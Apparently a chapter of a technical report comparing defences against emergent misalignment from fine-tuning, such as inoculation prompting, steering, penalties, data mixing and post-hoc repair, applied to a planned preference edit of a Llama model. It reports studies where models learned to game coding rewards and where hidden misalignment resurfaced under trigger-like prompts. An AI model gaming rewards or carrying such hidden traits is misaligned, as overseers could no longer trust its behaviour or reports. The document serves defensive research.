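Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The developer adds a system prompt asking for the unwanted trait to the training data, then removes the prompt before use. *Inoculation Prompting* demonstrates this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but often still in capitals. This is probably because the prompt already makes the model answer in Spanish, so training changes its general habits less.

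The same study used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause broad misalignment, including the one about unpopular tastes in art and music. Misalignment fell substantially in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour had no such effect. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues, found that a prompt works better the more strongly it brings out the trait in the untrained model. A team can therefore compare candidate prompts with little compute before training. A prompt that is too strong can push the trait below its original level, as preventative steering can.

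MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation on models that learned to cheat on coding rewards. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the trait can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "evil assistant" prompt while training it on insecure code. Without a system prompt the model behaved much better, but innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers, which they did not do in the original model. In another experiment, a prompt with the opposite meaning to the training prompt also triggered the trait. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for a class, which earlier work had found harmless. This model gave misaligned answers 7.1%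 of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing.

Training conditions probably explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own answers and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the training prompt was 21.6% with another model's answers and 11.6% with the model's own. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data lowered misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. The assembly data has neither advantage, because it contains no reasoning and its answers come from another model's simulated citizens.

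In a preference edit, an inoculation prompt can also keep the target preferences from generalizing. If the team puts "Answer as the citizen assembly would" in front of every training question, the prompt explains the new preferences, so the model may show them only when it sees that prompt. The inoculation prompt should describe only what the team wants to avoid, such as scorn for one party's voters.

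### How the defences compare

Kaczér and colleagues ran these defences side by side on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with harmful code and harmful legal, medical and security advice as the training data. They added two penalties. One discourages changes in the model's output probabilities on the training data, and the other discourages changes in its activations. They also tried adding 5% ordinary data, chosen at random or by a score:

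$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}}+\varepsilon}$$

L̄ is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models in predicting an example's answer, L is the original model's error, and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. An example scores high if the original model predicts its answer well and the misaligned models predict it poorly. Kaczér and colleagues then removed refusals from the chosen examples, because too many refusals made the model less coherent.

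The table averages their results over the four datasets. The third column measures the behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so a good defence keeps it high.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
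| Penalty on output changes | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering, "evil" vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen by score | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The chosen ordinary data gave the best balance between preventing misalignment and keeping the intended learning. Preventative steering and the penalty on output changes prevented as much misalignment, but they also prevented much of the intended learning. Inoculation was weak on this model and worked better on a 32-billion-parameter version, so it may also be weak on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

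The row for activation changes matters most for the assembly edit, whose safeguard was the same kind of penalty. The penalty in this row had no effect. It seems to have applied to the training examples, while the assembly's applied to general instructions, so the result doesn't show that the assembly's safeguard failed. But it does mean we can't assume that safeguard worked.

The penalty on output changes can also prevent a model from learning the intended change. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with the symbols swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these tasks, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. A preference edit also requires a model to reverse some of its answers, so applying the penalty to the training questions would hinder the edit.

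The methods rank differently under reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, reinforcement learning alone raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector added during training, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. The inoculation prompt and the ordinary data did not cause this harm.

The figures in the table come from single runs on deliberately harmful data, and Kaczér and colleagues tested for misalignment mainly with general questions. Adding chosen data is still a form of mixing, so it may leave hidden problems like those Dubiński and colleagues found.

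### Repairing an edited model

A small amount of further training can restore lost refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 10 safety examples were enough to stop harmful requests from succeeding after a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless samples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. General ability was largely unaffected. Even a few dozen refusals could teach a model to refuse too much, so the team should pair them with harmless requests that look similar.

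Larger repairs are less predictable. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) damaged models with several fine-tuning methods and then retrained them for safety. In Llama 3.1, DPO usually restored the most safety but made the model less useful. Some models became less safe after the repair, including some that DPO had damaged.

A repair can also remove a side effect in the test but leave it in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat answers. Misaligned answers almost disappeared, but they were still about ten times as common with the coding prompt as without it, at 0.41%. Most developers would call that repair a success. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is more worrying, because up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests of their models as agents after chat-style safety training.

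Steering a finished model avoids retraining, and Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering shows that it can more than reverse a loss. It also has the drawbacks that Chen and Arditi measured, and in Tang and colleagues' tests, strong steering against invention cut Llama's coherence to 40%. Some developers build a steering direction into the weights so it is always on. Glass, Tucker and colleagues did this to suppress refusals in five models, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026). The steering lost 69% of its effect on average, although the fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of the altered weights. Inspecting the weights wouldn't have revealed the loss, so a team that builds in a repair should test it again after any later training.

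Another repair, *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), treats the change in the weights as a mixture of signal and random noise, and trims the part that looks like noise. In one model, harmless fine-tuning had raised refusals of safe requests from 2.8% to 15.6%. Trimming corrected this, although it was tuned only on ability tests, and kept most of what the fine-tuning had taught. It may not help if the side effect is part of the signal, as a political drift from the assembly's votes probably would be.

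When a team knows which part of the training caused a problem, it can retrain without that part. Anthropic did this between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and the newer model was more honest but worse at business tasks. Removing part of the training also removes whatever good it did, so a team should test whether the problem is fixed and whether anything else got worse.

The effects of an edit also depend on the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) first trained a model on beneficial traits and then fine-tuned it on bad health advice. Its score on a professional health test fell by 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a model without the earlier training, and the protection was greater on broader tests of alignment. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a model also resists a legitimate preference edit.

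### What to do about the assembly edit

For the edited Llama, changing the data and retraining from the original model is usually better than adding a repair. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on one-letter answers takes little compute, and a fresh run doesn't carry over earlier damage that a repair might only hide. Every new version needs the full set of tests, including agreement with the assembly, because a repair can also undo the edit.

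| Finding | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assembly drops when the options swap places | The model learned to prefer a letter | Include every question in both orders and retrain |
| Refusals of harmful requests fall, and fall as much in the control trained on neutral questions | Fine-tuning of any kind weakened them | Add a few dozen refusals and as many harmless look-alikes, then measure both refusal rates |
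| Refusals fall only in the edited model | Something in the votes | Find the categories that fell, review the questions closest to them, and retrain without the worst |
| Views on guns or religion shift, though the assembly never voted on them | Linked opinions, or a new character | Add questions on those subjects with the original model's answers as the target, and keep some subjects back for testing |
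| New preference cycles appear around the trained pairs | The edit changed too few related preferences, or the votes were cyclic | Fit a ranking to the votes and train on the comparisons it implies |
| Misconduct appears only in the A-or-B format | A problem tied to the form of the training data | Don't patch it with chat examples; vary the format of the votes and retrain |
| The model still describes its old views | Its self-reports lag behind its choices | Add accurate self-reports to the training data, then measure the choices again |
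| Answers to open questions match the fitted utilities less often, as in the published results | Noise, or learning confined to forced choices | Run a null test with about 800 questions; if the fall is real, add open questions to the training data |
| Nothing exceeds the null test | No side effect, or too small a test | Report the largest change the test could have missed, and add questions if that is too large to accept |
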